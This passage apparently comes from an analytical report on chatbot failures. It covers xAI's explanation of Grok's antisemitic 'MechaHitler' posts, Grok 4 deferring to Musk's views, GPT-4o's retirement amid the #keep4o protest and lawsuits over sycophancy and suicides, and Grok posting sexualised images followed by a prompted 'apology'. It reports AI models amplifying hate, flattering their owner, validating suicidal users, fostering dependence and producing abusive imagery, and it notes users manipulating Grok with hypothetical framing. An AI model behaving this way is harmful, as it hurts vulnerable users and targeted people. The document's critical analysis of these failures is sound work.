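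The company then removed instructions and compared the replies. It singled out three lines, which Willison quoted. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer. The last told it to reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat information from the post.

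The Steinberg thread shows how these lines could work together. The conversation Grok received already contained hostility, and under the line about tone it had to respond in kind. It also had to be engaging and add something new, so simply agreeing was not enough. The line about causing offence removed a reason to hold back. Each reply then became part of the thread, so the next one had more hate to match. xAI described much the same effect, writing that the lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech in a thread and put engagement ahead of its "core values". 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have searched X and found screenshots of its own worst replies. OpenAI had removed a similar instruction, to match the user's "vibe", from GPT-4o's prompt in April.

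xAI's explanation was more specific than those Microsoft had given for Tay or Sydney, and it was based on an experiment. But xAI did not say how many replies it had generated or how often each line had produced hate speech, so readers can't tell whether one line caused most of it or whether the lines caused it only in combination.

They also could not have found the problem by reading the published prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the prompts' published history. The reason may be innocent, since xAI began publishing prompts only in May and could have removed the line before then. Even so, xAI did not publish everything the model received. Willison added that staff were updating the public copy by hand, and urged xAI to automate the updates.

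### What clearing the model leaves open

xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as quoted by The Post Millennial. In one sense the evidence supports this. The update changed the bot's instructions, not the model's weights, and xAI said that it had not affected any of its other services. Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, also found no reports of trouble from people who used Grok privately, outside the public replies on X. If the weights alone had produced praise for Hitler, private users should have seen it too.

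But none of the appended instructions mentioned Hitler or Jews. They told the model to be blunt, human and engaging and to match the tone of a thread. The content about Hitler and Jews came from what the model had learned in training, so the instructions may have been necessary but not sufficient to produce the posts.

xAI's ablations could not settle this, because they varied the instructions and kept the model the same. Someone would also have to vary the model, by giving the same instructions and the same threads to chatbots from several companies. If they all praised Hitler, the instructions would explain nearly everything. If only Grok did, xAI's training would deserve much of the blame. No such comparison accompanied the post-mortem.

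On the day the post-mortem appeared, Musk blamed the model. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not fixed the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected xAI's next foundation model to be much better.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because xAI was explaining why Grok had changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk was explaining why he could not find a prompt that avoided both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. But Musk acknowledged, as the post-mortem did not, that the model could easily go wrong in this way and that a prompt could only partly control it. xAI was responsible for the garbage too, since it had trained the model.

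Other explanations came from Grok's account, which mixes official announcements with automated replies. On the evening of 8 July, one reply called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This explanation blames an earlier version of the model, but Grok probably generated it, and Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on what a model writes about itself. Grok's later "apology" for sexualised images caused the same confusion.

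### Trolls, training and the published prompt

Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later referred to "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. In its post-mortem, xAI also cited "increased abusive usage" as its reason for disabling the bot.

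Users contributed to Grok's behavior. After Grok refused to write about Stancil, some got it to comply by calling the scenario hypothetical. Mowshowitz points out that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot might hide the provocation. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok also made Nazi references without being asked in some cases. And after Tay, xAI had good reason to expect trolls. By the end of the day, people on X were calling Grok "Tay 2.0". 80,000 Hours found that the account that introduced the name MechaHitler had been posting for years about breaking things until Tay came back.

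Many journalists suspected that the published line about politically incorrect claims had caused the offensive posts. eWeek noted that the posts appeared to start only after xAI's prompt changes that weekend, and the company had since deleted the line. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

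Mowshowitz doubted that this sentence could have caused Grok's behavior. He was confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had a similar effect, and he suspected that xAI had also trained Grok further. Walls pointed to a larger prompt change, which had removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and web search results. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read reported Walls's theory that the bot was already running Grok 4 before that model's official launch. As evidence, Walls noted that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk. Read thought Grok might have become antisemitic by imitating its owner.

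Mowshowitz and Read did not have xAI's list of deprecated instructions when they wrote. The list answers part of their objection, because it shows that Grok had received much more than one provocative sentence. No public evidence shows that xAI had secretly switched models.

The timing is a better reason to doubt that the code change explains everything. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* says the antisemitic remarks came to light at the weekend, before the code change on Monday night. Mowshowitz also dates some replies before the Hitler posts, including one about Jewish executives filling films with progressive ideology. If these dates are right, the deprecated instructions can't have caused those replies, and the weekend's prompt changes or the model itself are more likely causes. The neutral reply from Monday that 80,000 Hours found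 still suggests that something changed sharply that night. The weekend's changes may have made Grok more partisan, and the code change may then have made it much worse.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a later test in which the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test supports both xAI's view that prompts matter a great deal and Musk's complaint that they can't fully override what a model has learned, though it did not measure antisemitism.

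### Old lines and a new model

xAI deleted many of the July posts, which limited the harm but left outsiders to work from screenshots. It also removed the deprecated code, "refactored the entire system", reran the threads that had set Grok off and published the new prompt. All of this fits the cause it gave.

xAI's treatment of the published line permitting politically incorrect claims is harder to interpret. It deleted the line after the scandal broke, did not list it among the causes and had restored it by 15 July. If the ablations were sound, this was reasonable, because the line was harmless and deleting it had been a precaution. Yet the line closely resembles one that xAI did blame, about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. The main difference is that the restored line required evidence for such claims.

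xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of 9 July, and Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world". Czopek notes that xAI had planned the launch before the Hitler posts, so it was not a remedy for them, although it replaced Grok 3 while people were asking what was wrong with it. In an account published after the launch, xAI said the old model was not at fault, which implies that a new one would not have helped.

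xAI also released the model without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Outsiders therefore could not see what xAI had tested. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called the company's conduct "reckless" and "completely irresponsible", as the headline of Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible*, has it. They worked for its competitors, which one of them acknowledged, but the missing report was a matter of fact.

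### MechaHitler as a surname

Within days, Grok 4 drew criticism for two behaviours, which xAI explained in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet because it had none, found jokes about Grok's posts from the previous week, and answered "MechaHitler". Articles and memes about those posts were still online after the posts were deleted, much as transcripts of Sydney remained available after Bing Chat was restricted.

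Grok 4's other habit was looking up Musk's opinions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's posts before replying. The Decoder found that it did this for political questions but not for one about the best type of mango. Its known system prompt contained no instruction to do so. Willison guessed that the model "knew" xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and so treated his views as a guide to its own. xAI gave almost the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

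In this case xAI blamed the model's reasoning, which it had said three days earlier had nothing to do with the Hitler posts. It again changed the prompt, adding instructions to form answers independently of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" and not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. The instructions restricted Grok but did not change whatever training had led it to consult its owner.

Grok's bias toward Musk caused another embarrassment later in 2025, when it rated him fitter than LeBron James and able to beat Mike Tyson. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok. According to Particle News, xAI edited Grok's prompt again to stop it from using old posts by Musk, xAI or Grok itself as context.

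### Whether the errors were isolated

Each of xAI's explanations is plausible on its own. They look weaker beside what happened after each repair.

| Episode | Stated cause | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee added a line without approval | xAI deleted the line | Someone changed the prompt without approval in May |
| May | An unidentified person modified the prompt | xAI promised reviews, published prompts and constant monitoring | Unpublished instructions ran for 16 hours in July |
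| July, on X | A code update restored deprecated instructions | xAI removed the code and added tests | Grok 4 repeated the name MechaHitler from the web |
| July, Grok 4 | The model searched for its identity and its owner's views | xAI added lines to the prompt | Grok flattered Musk, and xAI changed the prompt again |

In February, May and July, somebody at xAI changed a public chatbot's instructions, and nobody stopped the change before it went live. This was a fault in the company's process, regardless of which employee made the change. xAI came closest to admitting this in May. In July it described its usual tests at some length but did not say whether the code update had gone through them. OpenAI had been more forthcoming two months earlier, when it blamed its own testing and its decision to launch.

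The political direction of the errors also needs explaining. The February line protected Musk, the May change promoted a subject he cared about, and the July instructions told Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for defiantly not caring what others think. Mowshowitz wrote that "three (escalating) times is enemy action", suggesting that the incidents were not accidents.

Nobody has produced evidence that Musk ordered any of the changes, and 80,000 Hours, which is very critical of him, treats the July episode as an accident that baffled the company while it was happening. It is therefore too strong to say that someone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. A better explanation is that Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot and, because retraining a model is slow and expensive, staff kept trying to get that result with a few sentences in the prompt. If most of a company's edits push a chatbot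 in one direction, most of its mistakes will too. Somebody at xAI had deliberately written the deprecated instructions, though they may have returned by accident.

### Musk and X in the dock

Nobody has counted whom the press blamed, but articles after the July posts mostly blamed Musk or his company. Fortune (2025) wrote that Musk had "prioritized speed over safety". Czopek attributed the posts to training on material from X combined with Musk's wish to avoid anything "woke". The Anti-Defamation League called Grok's behaviour "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic" and warned that it would encourage the antisemitism already growing on X. Stancil asked for lawyers to sue X and force it to disclose why Grok had started publishing rape fantasies about him.

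Some users called for MechaHitler's return. One complained that xAI had "lobotomized" Grok, using the same word Sydney's admirers had used in 2023. Grok replied that xAI had merely fixed a bug that made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts".

In Turkey, the authorities acted against Grok's posts. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked access to some of its content after officials said it had insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) called the block the country's first ban on content from an AI tool, and the chief prosecutor opened an investigation. The order covered only about 50 posts, according to the law professor Yaman Akdeniz, quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), although some outlets reported that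 Turkey had banned Grok. The court could block the posts without deciding whether a prompt, a model or a user had caused them.

After Grok insulted Prime Minister Donald Tusk and others, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, blamed Musk for lifting the chatbot's restrictions, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. He rejected free speech as a defence, telling a radio station that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", Polskie Radio reported. On 9 July he asked the European Commission to investigate and possibly fine X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. He also warned that Poland could ban the platform.

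The law suited his argument because it concerns what a platform did about a foreseeable risk and doesn't require proof of which line of a prompt went wrong. The Commission later opened a formal investigation of X over Grok, and PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister* reports that the investigation covered sexualised images the chatbot had allegedly generated.

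## August 2025 to 2026: GPT-4o is replaced, and users and lawsuits blame OpenAI

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many of them defended GPT-4o and blamed OpenAI for taking it away. Within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it. During this period, bereaved families were also suing OpenAI for having released the model.

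### Two removals in six months

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models at once. Instead of users picking a model, a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned at length. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI gave no notice and the router failed immediately. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, according to Wu's (2026) study of the protest, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

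*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* says OpenAI brought back the older models because the router failed. OpenAI later gave a different reason: some paying users had asked for more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

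On 15 August OpenAI also announced that it was making GPT-4o's replacement, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". Dataconomy quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. People who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get replies from a different model when they most wanted GPT-4o.

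On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, the chatbots that customers configure for themselves. The company also kept GPT-4o in the API, but on 17 February it removed the version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest fixed version still on offer dated from November 2024. Developers could therefore no longer use the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had been talking to in 2025.

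### A better product with less flattery

OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as a better product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) leads with coding, mathematics, writing and health, and discusses sycophancy much further down. There the company said that, since rolling back its April update, it had built new tests and trained the model on examples that would normally lead to excessive agreement. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

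OpenAI came closer to criticising GPT-4o in a separate statement on safety. Wu quotes the company as saying that GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the personality and creative help that people had missed. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention GPT-4o's sycophancy or the lawsuits. It treated the model's warmth as worth preserving and promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses".

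The 0.1% doesn't settle how popular GPT-4o was. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by late February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). One in a thousand of them would be about 900,000 people, although the number on any one day would be smaller. OpenAI had offered GPT-4o only to paying customers since August, so if the percentage includes people on the free plan, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it.

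The retirement was consistent with low use, an ordinary reason to retire a product, but that leaves open whether OpenAI thought GPT-4o was harmful. One member of its technical staff, who posts as "roon", did think so, writing on X on 6 November 2025 that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Roon later deleted the post, which Wu quotes. It blamed the model itself, which OpenAI did not do when it retired GPT-4o.

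### Whom the protesters blamed

One protester asked other admirers of GPT-4o not to hate GPT-5, writing, "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." The post appears in Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 English-language posts that used #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and applied ten categories, and their agreement was high.

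About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named their chatbots and believed that only GPT-4o could sustain these companions. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others had built business routines around the model and suddenly lost them.

Users often directed their anger at OpenAI or Altman. One wrote, "This feels cruel, Sam." Some also criticised GPT-5, and one accused it of deflecting blame and ignoring people's emotions.

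Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with coercive words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Language about friendship and grief showed no such pattern. This suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model gave people a reason to blame the company beyond the loss itself. The comparison can't establish that the lack of choice caused the protest, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

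Reactions also differed by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. Naito and a language model coded the posts separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. Attachment was the main subject of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The English posts included more insults, jokes and criticism of the company's governance. Naito attributes the higher Japanese share to a culture that defines the self more through relationships, but the study didn't measure this. Differences between the user communities, or in how they use X, could also explain the gap. Each post also received only one category, so one that mourned GPT-4o and condemned OpenAI might count only as attachment.

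Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, which 6,270 accounts published under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into Wu's categories, and it classified 57,419 as clear enough to code. The main theme was experiences with GPT-4o in 14.89% and OpenAI's response and trustworthiness in another 15.30%. Wu calls these two together, at 30.19%, the largest thematic group.

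That combined figure doesn't measure blame, because it includes praise for GPT-4o as well as distrust of OpenAI. People's demands are more informative. In 46.26% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. In 42.14%, they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o, and in only 1.13% did they seek compensation or a similar remedy.

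Wu's percentages are provisional. A human researcher has checked a sample of 200 posts for the coding of users' reasons for keeping the model, and agreement was moderate to good, but nobody has yet checked the themes or demands in the same way. The accounts also averaged almost ten posts each, so a committed minority may have written a large share of the posts.

People who disliked GPT-4o, or didn't notice that it had gone, had little reason to use #keep4o. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a broader group, using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI to compare reactions before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Users complained about the forced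 upgrade, the loss of GPT-4o, broken workflows and worse performance. The mood partly recovered after GPT-5.1. Reddit users were therefore unhappy well beyond the #keep4o campaign, though some were simply disappointed with the new product.

As in the #FreeSydney protest of 2023, users treated the chatbot as the victim of its maker. Researchers collected enough posts about GPT-4o to show that the demand for accountability was common within the movement, though not necessarily among the public.

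### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small member of the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, including ones about grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model went through every conversation five times, receiving the same ten user messages each time, which produced 2,100 replies. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

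| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising and responding to a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in the two safety measures were. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger, and GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman consider this result the most critical for safety. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

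If these results hold for the models people actually used, replacing GPT-4o made ChatGPT more likely to detect that a user was in distress, but also more likely to give that user advice better left to a professional.

Keeman and Keeman's study is weaker evidence about what users had lost. GPT-5-mini was not the main model that replaced GPT-4o, and the version of GPT-4o tested through the API may not have been the ChatGPT version that people missed. All three models scored close to nine for empathy, so there was little room on the scale for a difference to show. The scoring system also comes from a company that the study's first author founded, and nobody had yet validated it against human experts' ratings.

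Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its best replies and overlooked its failures. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable movement. They say this is because few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is possible, but they did not ask any users. Users may also have been right that GPT-5 felt colder, since a chatbot can acknowledge someone's feelings correctly in a tone they dislike.

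### What the lawsuits blame

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions that contributed to his death. The Raines claim wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

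Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it rolled back in April, so that update can't have contributed to his death. His parents are suing over GPT-4o as OpenAI had offered it for months before the update, so the rollback did not address their complaint. They accuse the company of releasing the model despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

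Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some from families of people who had died and others from users who said ChatGPT had harmed them psychologically. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that in one of them, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, for his mental illness and suicide.

The plaintiffs' lawyers set out their shared case in a memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They accuse several OpenAI companies, and Altman personally, of inadequate testing and failing to warn users. They also fault specific design choices, several of which resemble what the protesters loved.

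| Design choice | What GPT-4o's defenders valued | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like warmth | Comfort and company | Mannerisms calibrated to imitate empathy |
| Affirming replies | Support without judgement | Sycophancy that mirrors and affirms users' emotions |
| Memory | A shared history | A store of intimate details that fosters dependence |
| Constant availability | A steady presence in a difficult life | A substitute for relationships with people |

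The lawyers asked for one court to manage the cases together, writing that they involved the "same AI product (and even version)". The suits concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated it repeatedly, so people who used it months apart may have talked to different versions. That could matter if a plaintiff has to prove which behaviour contributed to a particular injury.

Another lawsuit blames Microsoft as well as OpenAI. The executor of Suzanne Adams's estate filed it in December 2025, after Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Edelson PC says the complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusion that his mother was a threat.

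### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI had not blamed users for the flattery in April 2025, but in court that November it blamed Adam Raine. Its filing attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also pointed to its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said it "tries to find fault in everyone else".

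OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), offered the family sympathy and did not repeat the word "misuse". It said that the complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the court needed the full picture, including "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal.

The request for context is reasonable, since a few excerpts can't show how a months-long conversation developed or what else was happening in someone's life. Defendants also commonly raise every defence they have, so the list in the filing is not the considered account of the cause that a post-mortem should give.

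The misuse argument is harder to accept when assigning blame. A rule against discussing suicide may deter a troll, but a person in crisis may break it because they need help. OpenAI had reason to foresee such conversations, because around 2020 Gretchen Krueger had tested how its technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts. The company could still argue that it had not foreseen this course of events, or that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Those arguments depend on the transcripts and on what its staff knew, rather than on whether the teenager followed the terms of use.

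### What retirement changed in law

At a hearing on 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the California cases. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the executor of the Adams estate opposed it. Murphy's written order of 3 February covered twelve cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen, but Murphy had left one out because he lacked evidence that the lawyers in that case had given proper notice. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

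Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the proceeding as arising from OpenAI's "GPT-4o product". OpenAI failed to stop a parallel suit on behalf of Soelberg's own estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. None of these rulings decides whether GPT-4o was defective or caused a death.

The retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 does not seem to have changed the plaintiffs' position much. Their claims concern how OpenAI designed and tested the model, what it told users and what happened to particular people, none of which the retirement can change. OpenAI cited low use as its reason and did not admit a defect. The timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits influenced the decision.

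GPT-4o's retirement could affect the evidence in the lawsuits. To reproduce a conversation, a plaintiff's expert would need the version of GPT-4o, the system prompt and the memory that ChatGPT used at the time. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, and the latest fixed version in the API dates from November 2024. The plaintiffs may therefore depend on what OpenAI has kept and what a court orders it to hand over.

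On 16 October 2026, eight months after GPT-4o's retirement, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have also sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That complaint is about dangerous medical advice rather than emotional dependence, so removing a warm and flattering model would not necessarily have prevented the harm.

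The retirement ended the protesters' access to a model they had been paying for, but few asked for compensation. Most of their demands were for OpenAI to explain its decisions, keep models available and let users choose.

### One replacement, two complaints

A family that believes GPT-4o encouraged a suicide can see its removal as a safety measure that came too late for them, while someone who relied on the model to get through bad evenings can see the removal as an injury. Both may be describing the same behaviour, because a chatbot that always responds kindly and remembers what people tell it can comfort one user and draw another further into a delusion.

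The two complaints are also compatible. OpenAI could have been wrong both to encourage people to depend on GPT-4o and to remove it overnight once they did. The first fault would make the second worse, because an abrupt removal could hurt people more if they depended on the model more. The families blame OpenAI for what it released, and the protesters blame it for how it removed the model.

The protesters and the plaintiffs disagree about how much users' choices should count. The protesters wanted OpenAI to respect their preference for GPT-4o. The plaintiffs argue that the product's design fostered dependence. If they are right, a person's wish to keep using it is poor evidence that it is good for them. But attachment doesn't prove harm, and some protesters just needed a tool that worked. Nobody can tell from a post on X whether its writer was benefiting from the chatbot, becoming dependent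 on it, or both.

Replacing GPT-4o also only partly fixed the faults that the lawsuits describe. GPT-5 was less sycophantic in OpenAI's tests, but ChatGPT remained available at all hours, and its memory is a feature of the product rather than of one model. Within eight days of launching GPT-5, OpenAI was making the model warmer.

OpenAI had tried a compromise in September, when it kept GPT-4o available but sent some sensitive conversations to other models. Protesters objected to that too. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed this kind of interference with the model's behaviour. Lai proposes gentler ways to retire a model, such as archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These would meet many of the protesters' objections, but optional access would leave GPT-4o available to the people most attached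 to it, who may include those the plaintiffs say it endangers.

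## December 2025 to 2026: Grok's sexualised images, its "apology" and the case against xAI

In the last days of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised, although a user had requested the apology and xAI had said nothing. X then blamed the users. It restricted image generation in January 2026 but did not announce withdrawing or replacing any model. By early December, British and European regulators were still investigating X, and Virginia and Oregon had sued Musk's companies.

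### Nine days of images

Strangers replied to women's photographs with requests as simple as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same threads, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Present Age. Samantha Smith, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, tried such a request on a photograph from her First Communion, and it worked.

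The New York Times (2026) counted Grok's images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

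The pictures came from Aurora, an xAI image generator paired with the chatbot. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but would show people in revealing clothes. xAI had therefore set a limit, but it still allowed much of what users were asking for.

xAI also had warnings. In summer 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for suggestive content, and a reporter for The Verge who selected it got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. By the last quarter Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

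### An apology on request

On 28 December Grok posted an altered image of two young girls. A user later asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened to anyone lacking context", a prompt quoted in Ars Technica's *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints the resulting letter, addressed to "Dear Community" and signed "Sincerely, Grok". It described the image and included the sentence "It was a failure in safeguards, and I'm sorry for any harm caused", along with a claim that xAI was reviewing the matter.

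Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok's account posted a letter, signed "Unapologetically, Grok", that said, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Other people had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

Newsweek used the contrite version for its headline, "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters wrote that "Grok says safeguard lapses" led to the images, though it later changed its headline and added reporting. CNBC said Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem.

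xAI itself had told Reuters only "Legacy Media Lies", in an automatic reply. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), published on 2 January, reported that the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk contained no official acknowledgement.

### What the apology could show

An apology is evidence of regret only if it would have been less likely without the regret. Grok would almost certainly have written a heartfelt apology when asked, whether xAI's managers were appalled by the image or did not care at all, because the model and the request would have been the same. The letter should therefore not change a reader's estimate of xAI's regret.

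The letter also isn't evidence that the chatbot felt remorse, even if language models might have something like feelings, because a different request produced the opposite sentiment. The letter contained the words "I generated", but Aurora had made the picture and a language model wrote the text.

Parts of such a letter can still be true. Anyone could check the description of the image against the thread. But the letter also included the claim that xAI was reviewing its safeguards, and a chatbot has no information about discussions among its developer's managers unless somebody supplies it.

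Another of Grok's replies looked more official. Futurism's *Buck Stopper* reported that Grok told a user who had spent days reporting the problem to it that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". This user does not seem to have asked for an apology, so the reply was less obviously a performance, but nobody at xAI had confirmed it. Wired, cited by Techdirt, found that Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes on 6 January. X announced its first restriction two days later.

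### Headlines about a sorry chatbot

The Present Age argued that the headlines let "the actual humans who made actual decisions completely off the hook". It said the headlines should have reported that xAI had dismissed questions about sexualised images of children with an automatic insult. Techdirt called the coverage malpractice and complained that most outlets had left out the user's prompt.

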